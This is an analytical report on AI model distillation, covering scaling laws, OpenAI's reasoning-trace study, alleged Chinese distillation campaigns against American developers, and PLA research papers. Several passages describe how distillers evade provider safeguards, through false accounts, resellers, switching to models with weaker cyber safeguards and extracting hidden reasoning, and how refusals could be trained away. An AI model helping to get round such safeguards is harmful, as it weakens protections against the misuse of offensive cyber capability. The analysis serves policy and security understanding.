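These experiments each compare a handful of models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a general formula. Working mostly at Apple, they trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of text, and measured how well each model predicted English web text it had not seen. Their measure is the cross-entropy loss on the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the loss follows

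L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results. E is the part no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The rest shrinks, with diminishing returns, as the model or its training data grows.

A distilled student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation:

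L_S = L_T + P × (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′

P = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens on which the student learns from the teacher. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so it measures how well the student learns. The remaining constants are positive. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. A student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher's loss exactly.

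The multiplier P explains the odd result. As the teacher improves, its loss L_T falls, but both factors in P rise, so the penalty grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teacher has a loss of 2.40 and its student has a penalty of 0.20, for a total loss of 2.60. A better teacher has a loss of 2.30, but the student imitates it less well and the penalty is 0.33. The student's loss is now 2.63, which is worse. Busbridge and colleagues observed this effect. As the teacher improved, the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's, until the student could no longer benefit from the teacher's improvement.

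A more capable teacher can sometimes produce a worse student, an effect engineers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well each model learns, which includes how much data it has had. Earlier explanations had often focused on the difference in size. A distiller can usually avoid the problem by picking a larger student or a less advanced teacher. But an institute that has to fit a model onto a small device may gain nothing by replacing last year's closed model with this year's as the teacher.

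The formula also shows when distillation is worth doing. Ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough data and computation, but it needs more of them when the student is larger. If the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student from it, ordinary training is better from the start. A developer who distils another company's frontier model is in a better position, because that company has already paid to train the teacher.

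These students were pre-trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, which customers of a closed model can't see, and predicting web text differs from writing software or planning an operation. The fitted constants are therefore of little use for predicting how well a 32B student fine-tuned on an API's answers would perform. The capacity gap probably carries over, because it comes from the student's limits, not from how the teacher's output is delivered.

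### OpenAI's test of reasoning traces

DeepSeek owned the teacher, R1, and could train its students on R1's full reasoning, whereas the developers of closed American models often hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much a student's skill in cyber operations depends on access to the teacher's full reasoning.

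OpenAI began each training run with the same pretrained student. For the baseline, the student learned from what customers normally see: the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools. For the comparison, the student had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the most detailed press account of the results. OpenAI first fine-tuned the students on this material, and at that stage those with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* also reports.

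OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, and most of the advantage disappeared. What remained depended on the inference budget, which is the limit on how much computation a model can use while it works on a problem. OKDiario reports that the student with exact traces was now ahead only at the largest budget tested, and that the student without them did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says less precisely that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", which is consistent with OKDiario's account but omits the other student's lead at smaller budgets.

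A plausible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it can generate enough text to finish. Reinforcement learning may also have let the student trained on summaries work out a shorter way of reasoning, and so recover much of what the summaries had left out. If so, hiding the traces makes distillation more expensive without preventing it. It most hinders distillers who can't afford reinforcement learning and those who want the best possible performance regardless of running costs.

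OpenAI takes the results as evidence that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills, and it has made its newer models' traces much harder to extract. The fine-tuning results and the results at the largest budget support that view, but the other results are evidence against it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its traces secret, and no outside group has replicated the study on OpenAI's models, as far as the press accounts show. The comparison measures how much exact traces add to visible output, but not how much a student gains from visible output alone, which matters more to a military user who can't get the traces.

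### Where copying falls short

The student's size and earlier training are the main limits on how much ability it acquires. In the experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, the 13B model gained more than the 7B model from identical examples. R1's students did best in mathematics, where their Qwen base models were already strong. A military institute can choose a larger open-weight student, but it then needs larger computers, which are acceptable in a data centre but may be impossible to fit on a vehicle or a drone. Facts are the hardest thing to store in a small model, so a distilled model for field use would probably need a searchable set of documents alongside it.

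What a student acquires also depends on which tasks its training data covers. Training on broad conversations did not improve the factual accuracy of Gudibande and colleagues' students, because few of the conversations resembled the test questions. A distiller therefore has to know in advance which tasks matter and ask the teacher about them. Skills do spread to related tasks, however, and OpenAI is concerned that a student trained on harmless programming and defensive security work may learn skills that also serve an attacker. A provider therefore can't be sure that refusing every openly offensive request will prevent a student from acquiring offensive ability. But the spread has limits, and nobody can tell how far it has gone without testing the student on each new task.

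Long tasks with tools are harder to copy than single answers. DeepSeek's paper reports that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator and had improved little on software engineering, so its students' high scores are not evidence that they can do such work. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 per cent of such tasks, and a student that manages 97 per cent finishes about 5 per cent, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but this helps the student only if it has learned how to recover.

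A distiller can train a student on records of the teacher using its tools, as OpenAI did in the study that gives the most direct evidence that exact reasoning can help a student with this kind of work. In February 2026, university researchers and employees of the Chinese company Meituan presented a method in which OpenAI's GPT-4o helped prepare small models to coordinate AI agents on programming problems, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. Coordinating agents is a more limited job than doing all of their work. Records from a commercial coding tool also show the teacher using only that tool, so the student would have to practise separately on a military network's own software.

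R1's students are a favorable example because they were trained on complete reasoning traces with the developer's cooperation. A military institute distilling a closed model would normally have no such cooperation, and the model's reasoning would be hidden. The institute might make up part of the difference through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's second result suggests, but that requires problems with checkable answers, which military assessments seldom offer.

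The remaining limit is computation, though fine-tuning itself takes little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. Assuming, for illustration, that R1's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them with a 32B student would take about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations. By the same rule, DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, over 4,000 times as many, to pre-train R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

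Reinforcement learning adds considerably to the computing power needed for training, since the student has to make many attempts at every problem. Using the trained model takes computing power too. The best results in OpenAI's study required the most computation at inference, and the model has to repeat that computation for every question. This is one reason why distillation, as Reuters notes, does not remove the need for advanced computing power. Export controls on chips can therefore still constrain an armed force that has distilled a model, particularly if it wants to run thousands of copies at once.

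### Why narrow military tasks copy well

Much military work is repetitive. A headquarters may want a model to extract unit names and locations from reports in a fixed format, sort incoming messages by subject, or translate equipment manuals. The inputs are similar, and a person can check the outputs. A few thousand examples can cover most of the inputs such a model will receive, as 6,000 did for the factual questions in Gudibande and colleagues' study.

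The mathematics of learning from text supports this. In Zhao and Zhu's worst-case bound, the number of samples needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of different questions, so a task with a hundredth as many questions needs about a hundredth as many samples. General ability is valuable because it extends to requests that nobody foresaw. Those requests can't be listed in advance, so the student has to rely on its own pre-training to handle them. A distilled model can therefore match its teacher on the task it was trained for and still fail badly on others.

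A task is narrow in this sense if it varies little from one case to the next. Finding unknown flaws in software is specialised but not narrow. Each program is different and each search may take hundreds of steps, so the work draws on almost everything a frontier model can do. A student might learn to spot common types of flaw but still miss the unusual ones, which an attacker would most want a frontier model to find. Operational planning has the same difficulty, and there may also be no way to find out whether a plan was good.

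Even a narrow task has to be one that the teacher can do. A commercial model was presumably never trained on a country's classified radar recordings, so it can't pass on knowledge of them. The institute has to supply those examples itself, and distillation then contributes mainly language skills and general reasoning. Testing is just as important. The raters in 2023 thought the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT because the copies sounded like it, and a general watching a demonstration could easily make the same mistake. For outsiders judging a military project, a fluent demonstration or a good score on a public test is weak evidence that the model performs its intended task well.

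### Whether safeguards carry over

The 2023 experiment appears to contradict American developers' warning that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's protections. Gudibande and colleagues gave their student models the openings of sentences that tend to draw offensive continuations. Students trained on more ChatGPT data produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline much as ChatGPT did.

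Both can be right, because there are several kinds of safeguard. A refusal is text, so a student trained on the teacher's refusals learns to refuse as well, and the users' conversations from 2023 included ChatGPT's cautious replies. A distiller who keeps only useful solutions leaves the refusals out, and one who asks only about programming or mathematics may never receive any. In either case, the student learns the skill without any examples of when to withhold it.

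The student doesn't acquire the provider's filters, account checks or monitoring, because these run on the provider's computers, outside the model. Such safeguards can add considerable protection. DeepSeek rates R1's own safety as moderate compared with other leading models, but superior when combined with the company's separate risk-control system. A student trained on R1's answers would at best inherit that moderate level of safety.

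Many students may acquire little of the teacher's safety training. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to train the model that judged R1's safety during reinforcement learning. A student fine-tuned on R1's mathematical solutions gets few examples of the resulting behaviour, because safety rarely comes up in them. The student starts with any protections its own base model has, but DeepSeek warns in its paper that further fine-tuning can weaken a public model's protections.

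The evidence that students inherit the teacher's caution is also narrow. Gudibande and colleagues tested only whether models avoid offensive language, not whether they refuse to help with a cyberattack. An armed force has little reason to preserve either behavior. It wants a model that answers questions about weapons and targets, so it would probably treat any refusals the student inherited as a defect and train them away.

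## The distillation campaigns reported by American developers

Most of what the public knows about the distillation of closed models comes from the American companies that own them. These companies accuse commercial Chinese developers, not the PLA itself, of gaining access through false accounts and resellers and sending millions of requests. The American companies are probably right about the requests, but it is much harder to tell how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

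### Who accuses whom

In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. In February 2026 Anthropic published counts of exchanges (a request to Claude and its answer) for three Chinese companies. Google described a campaign against its models that month but did not say who was behind it, according to CNAS. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal affairs site Just Security.

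Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba in June, according to a news report on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext. In September it made much larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation the same month, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The US government also joined in the accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

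Everything in the table is an allegation by the party in the second column.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| | | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| | | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Google | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to obtain reasoning traces |
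| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek employees | Writing code to access American models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| | | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| | | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
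| | | Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days of June and July |
| | | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days of March and April |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot, for part of the activity | A July campaign to obtain hidden reasoning, involving 15,000 users |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens from several American developers' models since at least late 2024 |

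SCSP's October 2026 paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels Anthropic's February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified, even though SCSP, a Washington think tank, takes the threat seriously.

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if the September total includes every exchange counted in the June letter, at least 122 million of its 151 million exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missing from Anthropic's first count. Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

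An exchange also does not necessarily produce a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest may only have served customers. (Anthropic thinks one of those Moonshot customers was probably affiliated with the PLA. If so, a military user received a restricted model's answers without knowing it.) Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

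Other transcripts are not included in a company's count. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax did this to collect the customers' exchanges. The published counts could therefore overstate or understate the training data a company got from Claude.

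### What the campaigns were after

Most of the traffic targeted programming and long tasks that use tools. Anthropic says that in the February cases MiniMax concentrated on these skills, while Moonshot was also after data analysis, image understanding and skill at operating a computer. DeepSeek focused more on reasoning and had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also asked for harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its models to avoid topics censored in China.

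Anthropic says Alibaba targeted the reasoning traces of two Claude Opus models and used them to train three successive versions of Qwen. If the accusation is right, some Chinese institutes that use Qwen as a student model and have never queried Claude are starting from a model partly trained on Claude's outputs.

The Zhipu case matters most for military use. Anthropic says that before the release of a new model, GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice hacking problems. They first tried to collect solutions from Anthropic's Fable model, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to another American developer's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says the employees chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. A model's safeguards are apparently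 less effective against distillation when distillers can switch to a comparable model with weaker ones.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. This is some evidence that restricting a model to selected customers keeps distillers away, although Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

### How much text the campaigns collected

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS compares the total with the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. Applying the per-exchange range to each company gives very different totals.

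| Company and disclosure | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |
| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion | 42 to 113 times |
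| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 113 to 303 billion | 18 to 47 times |

CNAS writes that the February total would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of the set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most often, for about 1%. The February evidence suggests that DeepSeek collected less text from Claude than it used to fine-tune R1.

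In its September disclosure, Anthropic attributes about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek as it had before, all from two weeks in July 2026. These exchanges took place a year and a half after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, so they cannot have contributed to R1's development.

All these token figures are rough. Lambert's average comes from three campaigns dominated by MiniMax's programming tasks, which tend to produce long exchanges, and DeepSeek's grading requests may have been much shorter. In a long programming session, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a token count can include the same text many times. For Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, between a tenth and a quarter of all the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model. Alibaba may have collected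 that much, but it seems more likely that the average doesn't hold for its traffic or that much of the text was repeated.

The volume of text is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Training on 920 of R1's solutions improved one student far more than 150 million tokens of conversation improved the ChatGPT copies of 2023. Anthropic says its research found large gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

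Google's and OpenAI's cases are much smaller. CNAS estimates that Google's 100,000 prompts amount to 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. Johnson gives a count for only two days of OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July, when the company found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. At Lambert's rate, these would amount to less than half a billion tokens. But these campaigns sought hidden reasoning, which may be worth far more per token than an ordinary answer.

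### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" by comparing network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's public product plans, and Anthropic saw the company redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If Anthropic has described these links accurately, they are hard to explain innocently. But it hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't verify the links.

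OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it did not know whether all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic see different traffic, so their agreement is some evidence for their claims. But their reports are not entirely independent. The three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, by early April 2026, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They also compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has long argued for export controls on chips, and it presented its February findings as a further reason for them.

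The joint advisory should carry more weight, because intelligence agencies can have sources that no developer has. But its section on DeepSeek contains an obvious error. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when the only listed models that existed were the older members of the GPT-4 family.

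The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. Part of the claim could then be true, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period. Perhaps somebody merged lists from several campaigns and gave them a single date. Because of the error, the list can't support the claim that the American models on it helped to train the original R1, the version people usually mean. The error doesn't rule out that DeepSeek distilled American models.

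Oddly, the section on Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI has published that model's weights, so anyone can download and run it, and distilling it doesn't require getting around an access restriction. For both companies, the agencies list models and skills but don't explain how they connected the American model to the Chinese one.

Models made in China sometimes say they are ChatGPT or Claude when asked what they are, and some people treat this as proof of distillation. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, using prompts designed to make models contradict their official identity. They also measured how similar different models' answers were. By these measures, most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, except Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company ByteDance's Doubao.

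A model can learn to call itself by another model's name without distillation. Users have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, so a model trained to predict web text will learn that AI assistants often introduce themselves as ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues found stronger signs of distillation in base models, which have only been through pre-training, than in models that developers had trained further. This is roughly what one would expect if the names came from web pages, but it doesn't rule out deliberate distillation, because developers can also put collected answers into pre-training data. A model that calls itself Claude is perhaps slightly more suspicious than one that calls itself ChatGPT, since fewer Claude conversations are probably online, but neither name is strong evidence of distillation.

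DeepSeek has used the same explanation in its defence. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages that included text generated by other companies' models.

Chinese researchers have no reason to exaggerate what they took from American models, so their papers are a better source. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages, according to Mediafax. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. These papers show that training on American models' answers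 was ordinary practice in China, including at Alibaba, one of the accused companies, well before Anthropic published its first counts. They don't confirm the campaigns against Claude.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the company said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall, according to Quartz (2026). Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

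Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of covert, industrial-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the day before that the government could impose sanctions on foreign models built by stealing from American companies. In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

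Moonshot had made no public statement when Noqta (2026) reported on the accusation, and it did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. It has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. This blanket denial is difficult to believe because Chinese researchers have described such distillation in print.

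The claim about Fable 5 only narrowly fits the dates. Noqta gives 1 July as the model's launch date, 15 days before K3 came out. Some people must have had access earlier, since eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions restrictions on Fable 5 that took effect on 12 June. Pre-training a model as large as K3 normally takes months, so answers from Fable 5 can hardly have influenced that phase, but they could have been used in a last round of fine-tuning. Two weeks is short but possibly enough for a company that already has its software and accounts in place, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests.

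It is more plausible that older Claude models contributed to K3. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, which covers the last months of K3's development. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic, and the vast majority went to Opus models, not to Fable. If Anthropic's account is right, K3 probably learned something from Claude. The claim that Fable 5 was important to K3 rests on one sentence in an advisory that has date errors elsewhere.

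Similar accusations continued in October 2026, when the technology publication The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. When IBTimes UK wrote about the report, none of the three companies had confirmed it, and nobody had published server logs, account records or training data that would prove or disprove the claim.

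Alibaba has said little about the accusation against it. It did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the June letter, and Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that it had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either. Their article relied instead on Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also named three months later.

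### How much distillation contributed

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies wanted the data, but it can't establish how much of a model's ability came from that data, since a company may send millions of requests and also do a lot of its own research. The agencies' inference would be stronger if they had compared the distilled data with everything else that went into the models.

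CNAS agrees that the threat is serious but explains why nobody can make that comparison yet. A clean test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and keep everything else the same. Analysts would need the company's base model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American providers' records, and they have none of these. Even with them, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might soon be out of date because distillers keep changing their methods.

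Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, and lag further behind on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI. This pattern would appear if distillers had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but also if Chinese companies had simply devoted their limited computing power to the skills that customers pay for.

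CNAS relies on indirect evidence instead. It argues that it would be a remarkable mistake for well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market to put this much effort into something that didn't work. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies had to stop relying on shortcuts, and it notes that China has few firms selling the expert-written training data that American developers buy. The argument from effort is weaker than it looks, because access through false accounts may have cost these companies relatively little, in which case even a small improvement would have been worth having. A company may also distil mainly because its rivals do.

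Direct measurements of how much distillation improves a model exist only for small cases. Epoch AI tested some publicly available distilled models and found a meaningful improvement on particular benchmarks, according to CNAS. The smaller models distilled from R1 showed similar gains. But these student models were much weaker than their teachers and had received little other advanced training. A company like Alibaba or DeepSeek has its own reinforcement learning and data and a model already near the frontier, so the same examples should add less, though nobody outside these companies knows how much less.

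The timing of Chinese models' progress doesn't clearly show how much distillation contributed. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and widened to about 9 by November. Kimi K3 narrowed it to 5. Most of the catching up therefore happened more than a year before Anthropic published its first counts of exchanges. Earlier distillation could have gone unnoticed, however, and the narrowing in 2026 coincides with the largest reported campaigns. SCSP warns that a shrinking gap doesn't show what caused it, and credits Chinese companies with real engineering advances.

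Chinese sceptics give most of the credit to that engineering. Fudan University points to DeepSeek's work on model architecture, including a way of compressing what a model keeps in memory about earlier text. Someone who sees only a closed model's answers can't copy such designs, because the answers don't reveal how the model works inside. These improvements reduce the computing power needed to train and run a model, which matters a lot to a company short of chips. According to Mediafax, Chinese industry sources made much the same case to Reuters, but they said that better algorithms and architecture had also contributed, which doesn't rule out that distillation helped.

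Fudan University also accuses the Americans of double standards. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known academic models of 2023, were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and nobody called them a threat to national security. Fudan also says that American companies distil Chinese models, and cites Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker, because Cursor used an open-weight model. It further trained weights that Moonshot had published, which didn't require collecting another model's answers.

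Fudan's argument about architecture and the American argument about data are easier to reconcile than either side suggests, because a better architecture lets a company train more cheaply and good worked examples give it material to train on. Both the agencies' word "core" and the Chinese ministry's flat denial go beyond the published evidence. Distillation probably helped most with programming and work with tools, where the companies sent most of their requests and where good examples are expensive to produce otherwise. It can't have supplied the model designs and is unlikely to have supplied most of the broad knowledge that comes from pre-training.

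Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the Chinese companies, concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". They point out that training on another model's output doesn't always improve a model, and that working this output into an existing training process is a research problem. They mainly fear that distillation helps China and other adversaries build better AI, but they also warn that it may lead Americans to overestimate what China can do alone, much as American policymakers once overestimated the Soviet Union's missile production. If Chinese models depend heavily on answers from American ones, their developers would fall behind if they lost access to those answers. If Fudan University is right, losing access would slow the developers much less and would have little effect on the armed forces that use their models.

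## Chinese military papers that train models on GPT and Claude outputs

The American companies' accusations mostly concern commercial developers. Direct evidence of distillation by military users comes from Chinese journals, where researchers at PLA units, military universities and institutions with security links describe their own experiments. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 such papers and patents in July 2026. Some researchers trained small models on text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Anthropic's Claude, while others used distillation for purposes unrelated to American models. The best-known military case resembles an American university study so closely that the PLA unit may never have queried OpenAI's models.

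### How Reuters and Jamestown compiled the review

Jamestown shared its research exclusively with Reuters. Baptista reports that Reuters verified the academic literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links. Cheung published his own findings in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) on 30 July, a day before the Reuters story. *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, repeats the story without adding independent evidence.

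Cheung argues that some Chinese researchers are trying to copy the reasoning of Western frontier models and developing ways to hide the copying. He finds that these researchers have ties to the PLA, the defence industry and state research academies, and that distilled models are being developed for surveillance, public security and cyber operations. He told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are "systematically" capturing Western models' reasoning steps to adapt them for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

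Baptista reports that military researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems, and that distillation is widespread at institutions linked to the PLA. Distillation also includes shrinking a laboratory's own models, so many of these institutions may never have used an American model.

Neither article lists all the papers. Together they describe 18 Chinese works, including a law article and DeepSeek's R1 paper. In four of them, the researchers trained a model on the outputs of a closed American model, and three of those four have a military or security link. The papers that Baptista and Cheung don't describe may include more such cases, but outsiders can't count them.

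Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish results one to two years after the work is done, so the papers mostly describe experiments on the American models of 2023 and 2024. He concludes that they show the minimum of what China can do now. The delay is sometimes shorter, as one of his main examples, a paper from Xidian University, reached its journal on 2 April 2024 and appeared in the May issue. The delay is a good reason to think that Chinese researchers have since tried newer models, but a weaker reason to treat the published results as the minimum of what the armed forces can do, because an experiment that worked in a university laboratory may never have reached a military unit.

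### PLA Unit 96941 and an American study

Unit 96941 is the clearest military user among the three cases. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*, describes training a small open-source model to write code summaries. All six authors belong to the unit. A code summary is a short description, usually one sentence, of what a piece of software does, and it helps programmers navigate code they didn't write. The teacher was GPT-3.5, and the student had 350 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Cheung quotes the paper's finding that the two models' summaries showed "no significant differences" in accuracy, completeness or concision.

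Two years earlier, Su and McMillan (2023), of the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, had reported the same result with the same teacher and a student of the same size in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*. In June 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 for a one-sentence description of each of about 2.15 million Java methods (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source projects. They then fine-tuned several student models on the answers. They recommended jam, which had been pre-trained on 52 million Java methods.

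The 350-million-weight student's score for how closely its wording matched GPT-3.5's rose from 40.7 after 170,000 examples to 44.8 after 2.15 million. A student with 38 million weights got slightly worse over the same range, probably because it was too small to benefit. Fine-tuning the larger student on the full set took ten and a half hours on a workstation with one graphics card.

Su and McMillan also had 15 people with computing degrees compare the student's summaries with GPT-3.5's for 450 methods. The average accuracy rating on a four-point scale was 3.05 for the student and 3.11 for GPT-3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters preferred GPT-3.5's summary overall in 52 per cent of cases and the student's in 46 per cent. Five other people judged 150 of the same methods and preferred GPT-3.5's summary in 56 per cent of cases and the student's in 43 per cent.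 The student was close to its teacher but probably a little worse. Such a small model could come this close because summarising short methods varies little from case to case.

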